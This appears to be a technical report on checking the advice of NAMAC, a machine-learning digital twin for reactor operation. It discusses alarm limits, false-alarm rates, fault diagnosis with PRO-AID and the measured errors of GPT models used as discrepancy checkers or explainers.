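Both formulas trigger a scram whether the fuel is 65 °C cooler or 65 °C hotter than forecast, although only hotter fuel threatens the temperature limit. Lin describes a version that scrams the reactor only if the diagnosed temperature is above the highest temperature in the forecast and the gap exceeds a threshold. This prevents shutdowns when the fuel is cooler than expected. However, it compares the present temperature with a peak that may be well in the future. If the forecast is 610 °C now and 664 °C a minute later, fuel that has already reached 660 °C does not trigger a scram.

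### Delay

When the simulated operator did nothing in the 2020 test by Lin and colleagues, the fuel temperature peaked at 698.8 °C, 53.5 seconds after the fault began. In the 2021 demonstration, the first check came 90 seconds after the fault. The two studies used different versions of the simulator and different faults, so the times are not directly comparable, but on the 2021 schedule the first check would have come more than half a minute after the 2020 peak.

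Lin's version checks earlier, 40 seconds after the fault and then every 50 seconds. The peak in the 2020 run would have fallen between the first two checks.

The run without a response is a fair stand-in for one of the errors a checker has to catch, in which the operator accepts the advice but the healthy pump never speeds up. NAMAC had forecast a peak fuel temperature of 664.1 °C if the pump sped up. Without the speed-up, the fuel peaked 34.7 °C higher, a difference equal to 5.7% of the normal temperature. Lin's rule with a 10% limit would therefore not have raised an alarm as the fuel overheated, however often the checker ran.

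The quickest way to detect this fault is to check the pump's torque. The plant measures it, but Lin and colleagues' checker compares only power and fuel temperature. In the 2021 demonstration, a healthy pump's torque was due to rise by about 80 newton-metres over 50 seconds, or about 16 in the first ten seconds if spread evenly. NAMAC's projections for this pump were typically wrong by about 6.5 newton-metres, so a pump that had not responded at all would probably have stood out within about ten seconds. Fuel temperature reacts later because the coolant flow has to change first.

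### One learned model checking another

The checker compares the forecast with a fuel temperature estimated by the diagnosis twin. A drifting thermometer can bias both twins in the same direction, and their training data can do the same even when every sensor works.

Both twins were trained on fuel temperatures simulated by GOTHIC. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody has compared GOTHIC's peak fuel temperature with experimental data from EBR-II, and that a more detailed model of the fuel may be necessary. If GOTHIC's values were 30 °C too low under some conditions, two perfectly trained twins would both give 650 °C when the fuel was at 680 °C, and the discrepancy would be zero.

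The 2024 version of the checker runs a coverage check before it uses the diagnosis twin's estimate. If the present state lies outside the twin's range, the checker scrams the reactor without comparing anything. In Wang and colleagues' evaluation, about 99% of the estimates that passed the coverage check were accurate. That is encouraging, though "accurate" again means close to GOTHIC's results.

False alarms from the coverage check are much more serious in this design, because rejecting an accurate estimate after a recommendation shuts down the reactor, while rejecting one beforehand only loses the operator some good advice. In the earlier tests of the best-performing ensemble, the check rejected between 1.5% and 31% of accurate estimates, depending on the thresholds. Even the lower figure would be high for a check that can trip a reactor. The 2024 design already lets NAMAC choose from a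 collection of diagnosis twins before making a recommendation. If there were time, it would be sensible to try another twin at the checking stage before a scram.

### Setting the alarm limits

Wang and colleagues judge that each of the two 10% limits has a 0.9 probability of being suitable, which they describe as relatively low confidence. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.81, so by their estimate there is almost a one-in-five chance that at least one limit is unsuitable. They make finding better limits the priority for future work but do not propose a method.

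One approach is to calculate the smallest limit that avoids too many false alarms and the largest that still leaves time to act.

The smallest limit depends on the normal size of the residuals. When Lin tested the prognosis twin on familiar transients with projected torque curves, its typical error in fuel temperature was 2.4 °C, and the diagnosis twin added very little error. If the residuals follow a bell curve centred on zero, only one in 10,000 will be more than 3.72 times the typical error on the hot side, which gives a limit of about 9 °C. Real errors probably include more extreme values than a bell curve would have, so the limit would be somewhat higher. With the slightly noisy outlet thermometer from the earlier tests, the diagnosis twin's typical error rose to about 14 °C, and the same calculation gives a limit of 52 °C.

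To find the largest limit, engineers would take the difference between the forecast peak and 685 °C, then subtract the possible error in the diagnosis and the heating that occurs before a scram takes effect. In the run without a response, the fuel rose from about 606 °C to 698.8 °C in 53.5 seconds, an average of 1.7 °C a second. At that rate, allowing five seconds for detection and shutdown lowers the limit by 8.5 °C.

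| | 2021 demonstration | 2020 run | 2020 run with a better diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast peak | 608.7 °C | 664.1 °C | 664.1 °C |
| Room below 685 °C | 76.3 °C | 20.9 °C | 20.9 °C |
| Allowance for diagnosis error | 13 °C | 13 °C | 1 °C |
| Heating in five seconds | 8.5 °C | 8.5 °C | 8.5 °C |
| Largest usable alarm limit | 54.8 °C | None | 11.4 °C |

The 13 °C allowance is the largest diagnosis error in the 2020 run. With that allowance, no alarm limit would work for the 2020 recommendation, because even an immediate alarm could come too late. The third column assumes a diagnosis as good as that of the later recurrent twin, whose typical error on familiar transients was 0.2 °C. An alarm limit between 9 and 11.4 °C would then barely work.

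A fixed percentage cannot account for these differences. Any limit between 9 and 55 °C would have worked for the 2021 recommendation, but the 2020 recommendation needed a much tighter one. The checker could instead calculate a limit for each recommendation from the forecast peak. If the largest usable limit were below the smallest, no limit would work, which would be a reason to choose a safer action or shut down at once.

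### How many false alarms to expect

A checker that runs every 100 seconds makes 315,360 checks a year, so a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 gives about 32 false alarms a year, or one every 11 or 12 days. If power and fuel temperature each have that rate and either can trigger a scram, the total is about 63 a year. If a dangerous error occurs once in ten years, operators would see about 320 false alarms for each real one at the lower rate of 32 a year.

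Requiring both quantities to exceed their limits would cut false alarms to about one in 300 years if their errors were independent, but the errors are not independent because fuel temperature and power affect each other. The rule would also miss any error that appeared in only one quantity.

NAMAC's checker runs only after a recommendation, so it has few chances to raise a false alarm. With ten recommendations a year and two checks after each, a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 checks would produce one false alarm in 500 years. The same rate could therefore be excellent for a checker that runs only during rare pump faults but intolerable for one that supervises continuous automatic control. Checking every second would raise the number of false alarms further, though by less than simple multiplication suggests, because successive readings are similar and false alarms would cluster.

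To reduce a continuous checker's false alarms to one in ten years, engineers would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 3.2 million checks. If the errors follow a bell curve, this would raise the smallest temperature limit only from 9 to 12 °C. But the calculation is least reliable for such rare errors, so the result is only a starting point for tests.

### Choosing a response

NAMAC's designers chose a scram as the response to a large discrepancy. The 2021 paper describes the scram in one place as a signal to the operator and in another as a command that shuts down the simulated reactor directly. The difference matters when the fuel could overheat within a minute. *Using Generative AI to Implement the Discrepancy Checker* describes a version built on a language model, which is meant to alert the operator when a situation is outside NAMAC's scope.

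Engineers could also have the plant switch to a conventional controller that does not use machine learning. The NAMAC studies did not measure the cost or speed of these responses, so the entries below are rough engineering estimates.

| Response | Time it needs | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Scram | A few seconds for the control rods to go in | Hours or days of lost generation, and stress on components from rapid cooling |
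| Conventional controller | Seconds to switch, then up to a minute for the pump to respond | Some lost power or extra pump wear |
| Alert to the operator | Probably a minute or more to read, judge and act | A few minutes of the crew's attention, and less trust in the next alarm |

A scram is the safest choice when the cause is unknown, but unnecessary scrams are expensive. If a plant that generates 1,000 MW of electricity loses a day's output after each shutdown and sells power at $50 a megawatt-hour, each false alarm costs $1.2 million. Thirty-two a year would cost about $38 million. The failed pump also remains a problem after a scram, because radioactive decay in the fuel continues to produce heat that must be removed.

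Switching to a conventional controller is cheaper but can make matters worse. In the pump-fault case, an ordinary controller with its usual target would return the healthy pump to normal speed, undoing the action that was cooling the fuel. The fallback controller would need a target chosen for the fault, such as the highest flow the healthy pump can safely provide. Switching also helps only if the machine-learning system caused the discrepancy. If a second pump is failing, the fault remains whichever controller is used.

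An alert has little downside and lets the crew use information that the checker lacks. But in the run without a response, the whole accident took less than a minute, so an alert alone would have been too slow unless the operator was already watching for the problem.

The responses can work together if they have different limits. For the 2021 demonstration, the checker could alert the operator when the fuel was 9 °C hotter than forecast and scram the reactor automatically when it was 55 °C hotter. The crew would have 46 minutes to investigate if the discrepancy grew by 1 °C a minute, but only 27 seconds if it grew by 1.7 °C a second, in which case the automatic scram would probably have to act before they did. For the 2020 recommendation, the two limits would be only 2.4 °C apart, so the checker would have to go almost straight to a scram.

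## Finding whether a sensor, the model or the plant is at fault

NAMAC's discrepancy checker responds to every large mismatch with a scram, but the best response depends on the cause. Suppose the fuel again appears 70 °C hotter than forecast. If a thermometer is reading high, the fuel is fine and the crew should switch to another instrument. If the forecast was wrong, the crew should stop following NAMAC's advice and return to the written procedures. If the second pump has also begun to fail, the crew should shut the reactor down, and an operator who blames the thermometer could damage the core. The mismatch is 70 °C in all three cases, so the crew can't identify the cause from its size. Engineers can narrow the possibilities by comparing readings that are related by physical laws.

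### A heat balance

In steady operation, the coolant carries away all the heat that the core produces:

*P* = *w* × *c* × (*T*out − *T*in)

Here *P* is power, *w* is the coolant flow and *c* is the coolant's heat capacity, the energy needed to warm one kilogram by one degree. Near 400 °C, sodium's heat capacity is about 1.27 kJ/kg·K. For a reactor about the size of EBR-II, with a flow of 469.8 kg/s and a temperature rise of 98.7 °C, the formula gives 58.9 MW.

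If the power meter reads 60 MW, the residual (calculated minus measured power) is −1.1 MW. A steady offset of this size is normal, since the heat capacity is rounded and every instrument has a small calibration error, so the check relies on changes in the residual. For example, if the outlet thermometer starts to read 10 °C high, the calculated power rises to 64.9 MW and the residual rises by 6 MW.

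Three other faults would move the balance by the same amount: an inlet thermometer reading 10 °C low, a flow meter reading about 10% high, or a power meter reading 6 MW low. A single balance can therefore show that a reading is wrong, but not which one.

Small errors are also hard to detect. If the flow and power readings each have a random error of 1% and each thermometer has a random error of 1 °C, the residual has a typical error of 1.2 MW. A 10 °C bias would stand out, but a 2 °C bias would move the residual by only 1.2 MW, too little to distinguish from noise in a single reading. Averaging 100 independent readings would cut the noise to 0.12 MW but delay the alarm.

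A real loss of flow barely changes this balance once conditions settle, because the sodium gets hotter as the flow drops and the two changes cancel out in the formula. If the outlet temperature is rising and the heat balance still holds, the thermometer is probably right and the fault is in the plant.

### Fault signatures

More checks help separate the causes. In a simplified plant, the sodium flows from the core to a heat exchanger and straight back. The exchanger provides a second balance, because the heat the core's sodium loses there must equal the heat a secondary loop gains. The pumps provide a third check, because the measured flow should match the flow expected from their speeds. NAMAC's comparison of forecast and observed values can serve as a fourth.

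A fault's signature is the pattern of residuals it disturbs. The table assumes that one fault occurs at a time, after NAMAC has made its forecast, and that conditions have settled. It also assumes that the diagnosis twin uses the core's temperature readings but not its flow reading.

| Fault | Core heat balance | Exchanger balance | Pump balance | Forecast comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlet thermometer wrong | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
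| Inlet thermometer wrong | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Core flow meter wrong | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Power meter wrong | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Secondary-loop sensor wrong | No | Yes | No | No |
| Pump-speed sensor wrong | No | No | Yes | No |
| Pump moves less sodium than its speed implies | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Forecast wrong | No | No | No | Yes |
| Control rod slips | No | No | No | Yes |

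Five of the nine faults have a unique signature. Faults in the two thermometers share a signature, although a second thermometer at the outlet would distinguish them. A wrong forecast and a slipping control rod also share one. When a rod slips, the core's power really changes and the sodium temperatures follow, so every balance still holds and only the forecast is wrong. The plant would need an independent reading of the rod's position to tell a bad model from a slipping rod.

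Two simultaneous faults can look like a single, different fault. If the power meter and a secondary-loop sensor both fail, they disturb the same residuals as a faulty outlet thermometer. A program that chooses the explanation with the fewest faults would identify the thermometer as faulty. It would usually be right, because double failures are rare unless the sensors share a power supply or some other common cause of failure.

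To decide where to add sensors, Vilim (2022), in *Process Constrained Data Analytics for Sensor Assignment and Calibration*, starts with a list of faults to diagnose and looks for the cheapest set of sensors that can diagnose them.

### How PRO-AID reasons

Argonne's PRO-AID, the Parameter-Free Reasoning Operator for Automated Identification and Diagnosis, reasons from signatures in this way. It models only the healthy plant and works backwards to the fault from how the readings differ from that model. Vilim (2016), in *Operator Support Technologies for Fault Tolerance and Resilence*, rejects the alternative of simulating every possible fault and seeing which simulation matches the readings, because it is difficult to generalize.

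Nguyen, Ponciroli and colleagues, in *A Digital Twin Approach to System-Level Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, describe the method:

1. Engineers divide the plant into standard components such as pumps, valves and heat exchangers, and write equations for each from the conservation of mass, momentum and energy.
2. They fit the unknown coefficients to data from fault-free operation. For instance, the pressure lost along a pipe is *p*in − *p*out = *θ*₀ + *θ*₁*w* + *θ*₂*w*², where *w* is the flow and the data determine the three *θ* values.
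3. Where a sensor is missing, the program calculates the reading from the balances around it. Nguyen and colleagues call the result a virtual sensor.
4. The program forms as many residuals as the sensors allow. For each one, it records every sensor and component whose failure could disturb it, including those used to calculate a virtual sensor.
5. A statistical test decides which residuals have really moved, and the program looks for faults that would explain the pattern.

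Virtual sensors let PRO-AID monitor equipment that it otherwise couldn't, but they combine the errors of several real sensors. Residuals that use them are noisier and take longer to trigger an alarm.

The last step can be purely logical, as in the signature table, or it can use probabilities. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a fault given a pattern of residuals is proportional to

P(pattern | fault) × P(fault)

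The first term is the chance that the fault would produce the pattern of residuals, and the second is how common the fault is. Suppose the pattern fits both thermometers in the example equally well, but outlet thermometers fail three times as often because they run hotter. The outlet thermometer then gets a probability of 75% and the inlet thermometer 25%. Only the failure rates separate the two, so the accuracy of this ranking depends on the failure records.

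Argonne slides in Idaho National Laboratory's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Symposium 4.0* (2021) illustrate such a ranking with an out-of-calibration temperature sensor in a plant's feedwater system. Argonne's detailed published results for the feedwater system and for a sodium test facility use the logical version instead.

### PRO-AID on a working plant

Nguyen and colleagues tested PRO-AID on data from a pressurized water reactor. They studied two heaters, 1A and 1B, which warm the water on its way to the steam generators. Neither heater had its own flow meter, so the program used virtual sensors to calculate both flows.

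The team listed 19 possible faults in the two heaters and their sensors, with the signature of each across six residuals. All 19 are detectable, but only seven have a unique signature, based on a count of the printed signatures. Each of the other twelve shares its signature with one or two other faults. For example, fouling in heater 1A has the same signature as a fault in its steam pressure sensor, although fouling requires cleaning the heater and a sensor fault requires replacing the sensor. Some entries may be misprints, because the heaters are nearly identical but three pairs of matching faults don't have matching signatures.

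Other equipment had too few sensors for any diagnosis. Each drain pump had a single residual, which could reveal a fault but not whether it was in the pump or in one of its three sensors. The second pair of heaters were missing so many flow readings that the team couldn't model them.

Nguyen and colleagues also applied PRO-AID to a real anomaly. They fitted the heater models to data from a plant startup, between 40% and 100% power. Soon after the plant reached full power, both heaters transferred less heat than the models predicted, which disturbed four residuals. PRO-AID's two possible explanations were that both heaters were fouled or that the meter for total feedwater flow was wrong. The plant's operator later confirmed that the heaters were behaving abnormally, but nobody established the cause.

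Nguyen and colleagues considered fouling more likely, because the flow meter would have had to drift for 17 days and then stop. They also pointed out that a chemical treatment before the shutdown dissolves deposits in the heaters, and that these may build up again after startup. If so, the models had been trained on freshly cleaned heaters, and the later "fault" was a return to normal. PRO-AID could not have diagnosed this, because it treats a disturbed residual as evidence of a faulty sensor or component, even when the model is wrong.

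The team then added artificial sensor errors of 3 °C to the plant data. An error at the inlet of heater 1A disturbed five residuals, and PRO-AID identified the sensor uniquely. An error at the outlet disturbed four, which left three possible faults, in the outlet thermometer, the drain thermometer or the drain flow meter. Narrowing 19 possible faults to three would still save a technician a good deal of work. *Process Constrained Data Analytics for Sensor Assignment* (Vilim, 2021) reports that, in a separate exercise, PRO-AID correctly diagnosed sensor biases in feedwater-pump data from a utility that had not told the team what the faults were.

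### The liquid-sodium test

The test closest to NAMAC's setting took place at Argonne's Mechanisms Engineering Test Loop (METL), which circulates liquid sodium but has no reactor. *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (Dave, Nguyen and Vilim, 2024) describes the test and adds a language model to explain the results. PRO-AID monitored a heat exchanger in the loop that purifies the sodium, using thermometers attached to the outside of the pipes because the exchanger has none in the sodium itself.

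About 500 seconds into the run, METL's operators added 10 °C to the output of one thermometer, TC 117. Five residuals responded about a minute later. That pattern matched only one fault on the program's list, a failure of TC 117, so the program diagnosed the fault correctly.

PRO-AID could single out one thermometer because of how its residuals are built. Several residuals test the same heat-transfer equation, but each replaces a different thermometer with a virtual sensor. The residuals that replaced the three thermometers other than TC 117 all responded. The one that did not respond presumably replaced TC 117, because it was the only one that didn't use the false reading directly.

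This is good evidence that the method can work on real sodium equipment, but the test involved only one large error in one sensor. AIwire's *Argonne Leverages Generative AI to Empower Nuclear Plant Operators* (2024) says the system diagnosed "faulty sensors", while the paper reports only one, TC 117. Dave and colleagues do not give a false-alarm rate or report a test with a fault in the heat exchanger itself, which an operator would most need to distinguish from a faulty sensor.

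Dave and colleagues attribute the one-minute delay to the statistical test, which waits until it can rule out noise. In NAMAC's 2020 run without a response, a diagnosis as slow as METL's would have arrived after the fuel temperature had peaked. PRO-AID's equations also assume that conditions change slowly, because Nguyen and colleagues designed the method for gradual wear and drift. In a fast accident, the plant should shut down before the fault is diagnosed.

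### Idaho's explainable checker

Idaho National Laboratory's checker considers whether the model is wrong, which PRO-AID does not. According to the abstract of *Explainable discrepancy checker and diagnosis for digital Twin-based supervisory control system*, the checker uses records from an automated process for developing digital twins to learn how different sources of uncertainty relate to the results. In operation, it attributes a mismatch to the sources that contribute most and recommends changes to the model's parameters or configuration.

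An invented example shows how errors can point to their source. An electric heater warms a tank, and a twin predicts the temperature *T* from

d*T*/d*t* = *aP* − *b*(*T* − *T*room)

where *P* is the heater's power, *a* sets how strongly it warms the tank and *b* sets how fast heat escapes. With *P* = 10 kW, *a* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.001 (for time in seconds), the tank settles 100 °C above room temperature. During development, engineers run versions of the twin with deliberate errors and record what happens.

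| Error in the twin | Prediction error after 100 s | Prediction error once settled |
|---|---|---|
| *a* is 10% too high | +0.95 °C | +10 °C |
| *b* is 10% too low | +0.05 °C | +11 °C |

The final errors are almost the same, but an error in *a*, which is in the heater term, appears much earlier than an error in the heat-loss term. A checker that has learned this can use the timing of a mismatch to identify which term is wrong, then recommend a new value for it.

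The Idaho researchers tested their tool first on a synthetic temperature-control problem, then on a virtual Thermal Energy Delivery System, a simulation of equipment that stores heat and distributes it to users. According to the abstract, the tool reduced the mismatch and made control more robust. The abstract gives no figures for either test, so readers can't judge from it how often the tool identified the right source of the mismatch.

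Other Idaho work suggests what the tool has to distinguish. Lin, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Digital Twins in Thermal Energy Distribution System*, found that the inlet flow rates were the major source of uncertainty in one digital twin of such a system. Seurin and Lin (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification of a Physics-Informed Model based on Sparse Identification*, studied another twin, built by selecting a few terms from a long list of candidates to form an equation that fits the data. Such a model can be wrong because a coefficient is inaccurate or a term is missing, and changing the coefficients would only partly correct for a missing term.

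### What each tool needs to know beforehand

To use PRO-AID, Nguyen and colleagues needed the piping and instrumentation diagram, operating data that they could assume to be free of faults, and enough sensors to fit each component's equations. Modelling one feedwater heater takes at least six measurements. Argonne National Laboratory understates these requirements when it says that the diagram is the only plant-specific input PRO-AID needs. Needing only the diagram would save a plant from hiring an expert to build a detailed model.

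| | PRO-AID | Idaho's checker |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge needed | Plant layout and equations for each component | Records of how uncertainties affected the twin during development |
| Possible causes it considers | Faults in listed sensors and components | Sources of uncertainty in the twin |
| Likely mistake | Blames a sensor or component when its own model is wrong | Blames the twin when the plant has changed |
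| Usual next step | Inspect or repair equipment | Update the model |

PRO-AID's likely mistake wastes a technician's time, but the Idaho checker's is more dangerous because updating the model can remove the only sign of a real fault.

In the tank example, suppose the insulation tears and heat escapes 11% faster. The twin now predicts a temperature 10 °C too high once the tank has settled, with almost no error in the first 100 seconds. The checker learned to associate this pattern with a low value of *b*, so it recommends raising *b*. The updated twin matches the tank again, so the alarm stops and nobody repairs the insulation. A leak or a failing pump could go unnoticed in the same way if the checker adjusted a twin's inlet flow rate to fit the readings.

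Acting on the most probable cause can still hide a real fault. Suppose, in the reactor example, that one forecast in 50 is badly wrong and that a control rod slips during one forecast in 5,000. If only the forecast comparison shows a discrepancy, Bayes' rule gives a 99% chance that the model is at fault. A tool that updated the model every time would hide a slipping rod in about one of every 100 such cases.

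PRO-AID would also miss any fault that developed slowly enough if a plant routinely reset its residuals to zero. Nguyen and colleagues reset them at the heaters' new level of performance before adding the artificial sensor errors. This was reasonable for a test of sensor faults, but it also removed the unexplained drop in heat transfer from the residuals.

A program should never update a model parameter to a value outside its physical range. If the outlet thermometer reads 10 °C high, for example, a program could restore the core's heat balance by lowering sodium's heat capacity from 1.27 to 1.15 kJ/kg·K. Sodium's heat capacity is never that low at reactor temperatures, so a range limit would block the change and leave the thermometer as a possible cause of the discrepancy.

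Parameters that can physically change, such as the rate of heat loss, need a different safeguard. The simplest is to save a copy of the original model and keep comparing it with the plant. Suppose a fault adds 1 °C of error a month, the alarm limit is 9 °C, and engineers update the model monthly. The updated model's error would never reach the limit, but the original model's would after nine months. Someone would then have to find a physical reason for the change before accepting the new values as normal.

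## Using language models to check and explain

A diagnostic program such as PRO-AID produces fault codes and lists of residuals, which an operator still has to interpret. Researchers at Argonne and in the NAMAC group have tried to help with language models, which are programs that learn to answer questions from very large amounts of text. A language model could decide whether there is a discrepancy or explain another program's decision. A wrong decision can mean that no alarm sounds when fuel overheats, while a wrong explanation does harm only if it misleads the operator.

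### GPT as the discrepancy checker

In *Using Generative AI to Implement the Discrepancy Checker* (2024), Athe, Lin and Dinh had language models decide. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models that newer ones have since replaced. The team wrote a file of a few pages with some definitions, a table of limits and two rules:

*X*min ≤ *x*(*t*) ≤ *X*max for every measured quantity *x*

*y*(*t*) < *Y*limit for the diagnosis twin's estimate *y*, such as fuel temperature

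If a reading broke either rule, the model was supposed to alert the operator and recommend an immediate scram.

These rules check less than the earlier checkers did. According to the same paper, the 2021 reasoning-based checker applied logic to three measures: how closely the situation resembled the training scenarios, how far the plant had departed from the forecast, and whether an action had its expected effect. The GPT version received no forecast. If NAMAC forecast a fuel temperature of 610 °C and the fuel reached 680 °C, neither rule would be broken as long as the sodium temperatures stayed in range.

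The limits are also specific to one version of the simulated reactor. They allow 380–389 °C in the two lower plenums and 480–580 °C in the upper plenum. In the 2021 version, sodium normally enters the core at about 344 °C and leaves at about 443 °C, so a model that applied this file correctly would recommend a scram during normal operation. Engineers would have to update the file whenever they changed the twins.

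Athe, Lin and Dinh tried two ways of giving the models the rules. One was fine-tuning, which adjusts some of a model's weights using example questions and answers. It was possible only for GPT-3.5 and took about six minutes on some 7,500 tokens (words or parts of words), repeated three times.

Retrieval does not change the model's weights. In the GPT-3.5 version, a program split the file into chunks and converted each into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that passages with similar meanings had similar lists. It converted each question the same way, found the chunks with the most similar lists and passed them to the model with the question. For GPT-4, the team used OpenAI's built-in retrieval, whose details are not public.

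They then typed in readings by hand, without connecting the models to NAMAC or a simulator. The paper prints replies to these six prompts:

| Prompt | Correct reply | Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 with retrieval | GPT-4 with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-pressure plenum at 400 °C | Scram (maximum 389 °C) | Scram | Scram | Scram |
| Upper plenum at 600 °C | Scram (maximum 580 °C) | Scram | Limit not exceeded | Scram |
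| Fuel at 695 °C | Scram (limit 685 °C) | Scram | Limit exceeded, but no advice to scram | Scram |
| A sensor missing from the file, at 660 °C | No limit known | Scram | No limit known | No limit known |
| Is 385 °C allowed in the high-pressure plenum? | Yes | Yes, with the wrong limits | Yes | Yes |
| What are the upper plenum's limits? | 480–580 °C | 400–580 °C | Correct | Correct |

The fine-tuned model looks good in the first three rows, but the team found that it gave the same alert whatever the sensor or value. None of the printed prompts gives a normal reading in the same form as the dangerous ones, so the table can't show how often any of the models would raise a false alarm. In the fifth row, the fine-tuned model was asked to explain why 385 °C was allowed. It gave the range as 400–610 °C and concluded that 385 °C was inside it. The reading was allowed, but the model gave the wrong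 limits, and 385 °C is outside them.

GPT-3.5 with retrieval made a more dangerous mistake in the second row. It retrieved the correct maximum of 580 °C but then gave the answer that 600 °C did not exceed it. In a plant, this error would be a missed detection.

GPT-4 answered all six correctly. Athe, Lin and Dinh report that it made a few false statements in other tests, mostly when a prompt was ambiguous or lacked context, but they give no success rate for any model. Six correct replies are weak evidence, because a model that was wrong a third of the time would still get six in a row right about 9% of the time. The team calls the study preliminary and wants extensive testing and reliability analysis before anyone develops the idea further.

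The file was also too small to test retrieval properly. A real plant has thousands of pages of procedures, many of them nearly identical. The descriptions of the two lower plenums, for example, differ by only a word or two, so a retrieval program could easily fetch the wrong one. Both plenums have the same limits in this file, so the mistake would not have shown up.

Neither rule needs a language model in any case. One line of answer set programming does the comparison that GPT-3.5 got wrong, and gets it right every time:

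```
alarm :- upper_plenum(T), T > 580.
```

A language model might be useful despite its errors if it could apply written procedures that nobody had turned into rules, but the 2024 study didn't test that.

### Tests with newer models

Current models would very probably compare 600 with 580 correctly. But nobody appears to have published a repeat of the NAMAC test with models from 2025 or 2026, and the more recent studies cover somewhat different questions.

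The closest study is on electricity grids. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Numeric Anomaly Detection in Power Systems* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a model small enough for a company to run on its own computers, on simulated grid data. The task used the three-sigma criterion, which flags a reading more than three standard deviations from its average. If a reading averages 100 with a standard deviation of 2, anything below 94 or above 106 is an anomaly. The team compared several approaches, including prompts without examples, fine-tuning and a hybrid with conventional detectors, and also assessed the reasons the model gave. Ordinary code can apply this criterion exactly, so the hybrid and the quality of the reasons are more interesting for a reactor checker.

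*An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes a live connection to equipment, which the NAMAC test lacked. GPT-4o received 31 measurements from an electrically heated loop built to behave like a reactor. In one case, the power reading was zero although the voltage and current readings were 35.78 volts and 0.72 amps. GPT-4o attributed this to a fully inserted control rod, not broken equipment, and recommended moving the rod in 5% steps with 30-second holds. The explanation is plausible, but the voltage and current multiply to about 26 watts, so the power reading could also have been faulty. This was a demonstration, with no error rate reported.

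Lee, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model agent for nuclear reactor operation assistance*, built a system that helps operators with various tasks in a reactor simulator. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) tests models, with fine-tuning and retrieval, on the exam that American reactor operators must pass. A good score would show that a model has the relevant knowledge, but not how often it raises an alarm when it should, since a checker receives a stream of readings that are nearly all normal.

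A more promising arrangement keeps the language model out of the decision. *Complex System Diagnostics Using a Knowledge Graph-Informed and Large Language Model-Enhanced Framework* (Marandi, Hu and Modarres, 2025) describes a framework in which the model interprets the user's question and picks a tool, which then works out the diagnosis from a stored map of the system. The researchers report over 90% accuracy on key elements in a case study of a feedwater system. Up to one element in ten could still be wrong, which is too many for an alarm but may be tolerable when a technician checks the result.

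### Explaining NAMAC's advice from a knowledge graph

The NAMAC group has shifted its focus from making decisions to explaining. Athe and colleagues (2025) cite language models' weak reasoning and their tendency to hallucinate, or present false statements as facts. They propose building a knowledge graph, a network of things joined by labelled links, from the material engineers used to build the digital twins. A language model would then use the relevant parts of the graph to answer operators' questions.

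In a simple invented example, the graph contains the links "pump drives coolant flow", "coolant flow cools fuel" and "fuel has limit 685 °C". An operator asks why NAMAC recommends speeding up the healthy pump. The program retrieves the three links, and the language model turns them into a sentence that explains that this would restore flow and keep the fuel below its limit. The researchers want the system to offer explanations at different levels of detail, so an engineer could ask for more detail than an operator needs in an emergency.

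This leaves the model to word the answer and probably to do some of the reasoning that connects the links. If the program retrieves the link for the wrong pump, the answer can read as well as a correct one. The graph also comes from the same sources as the twins, so it is not an independent check on them.

A graph of general knowledge also can't explain why NAMAC preferred one option to another. Suppose NAMAC recommends 120% torque over 150% because the lower torque scores better on pump wear. An explanation drawn from the graph would be that more flow cools the fuel, which is true of both options and so doesn't explain the choice. To give the actual reason, the system would need NAMAC's records of the forecasts and scores. The 2025 paper describes the design but reports no results, so it is too early to know how often the explanations would be accurate.

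### Argonne's symbolic engine

Argonne's design also has a language model explain a decision it did not make. In the system that Dave and colleagues tested on the sodium loop, a Python program called the symbolic engine sits between PRO-AID and GPT-4.

1. PRO-AID calculates the residuals and sends the engine its diagnosis and recent sensor data.
2. The engine stores a graph of which faults and sensors can disturb each residual, and calculates statistics from the sensor readings.
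3. When an operator asks a question, the engine selects the relevant information and adds it to the prompt. The version of GPT-4 in the test could take only about 12 pages of text at a time.
4. GPT-4 writes the answer.

The operator can ask what the fault is, ask for an analysis of one sensor's data, or type any other question.

Press accounts say the engine does more than this. Enlit World quotes a statement that it constrains the model's output, "which acts to eliminate hallucinations", and AIwire reports that it filters and validates data. Dave and colleagues list constraining the output among their aims, but the only method they describe is choosing what goes into the prompt. They describe no check of GPT-4's answer before the operator reads it. Good input probably makes false answers less common, but it can't rule them out.

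In the printed answers, GPT-4 correctly reported the fault in thermometer TC 117 and listed the disturbed residuals, but gave two different residuals the same name. The repeated name may have come from the engine's own labels. If GPT-4 introduced it, a program that compared every name and number in the answer with the engine's records would have caught it.

Such a comparison would not catch poor reasoning. For TC 117, GPT-4 cited a sudden rise in the average and spread of the readings and a fall in spectral entropy, a measure of how evenly a signal's variation is distributed across frequencies. For TC 119, which was working, it also reported a rising average and spread and falling spectral entropy, but concluded that the sensor was normal. The changes in TC 119 were more gradual, so the conclusion is defensible, but an operator could hardly have reached it from the reasons given.

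The paper is also unclear about which program makes the diagnosis. In one place PRO-AID makes it, and in another the GPT-4 agent deduces it from the pattern of residuals. PRO-AID should make it, because matching a pattern to a list of faults is a task ordinary code performs exactly. Such code could also fill in a fixed sentence such as "TC 117 is faulty because residuals 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6 moved". GPT-4 is useful mainly for answering questions that nobody anticipated.

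Argonne National Laboratory now also uses a model that reads images to convert plant drawings into PRO-AID's input file. This saves a good deal of work, but it makes the diagnosis depend partly on a learned model. If the model misses a bypass pipe on a drawing, PRO-AID's equations will be wrong for that part of the plant, so an engineer should compare the file with the drawing before anyone uses it.

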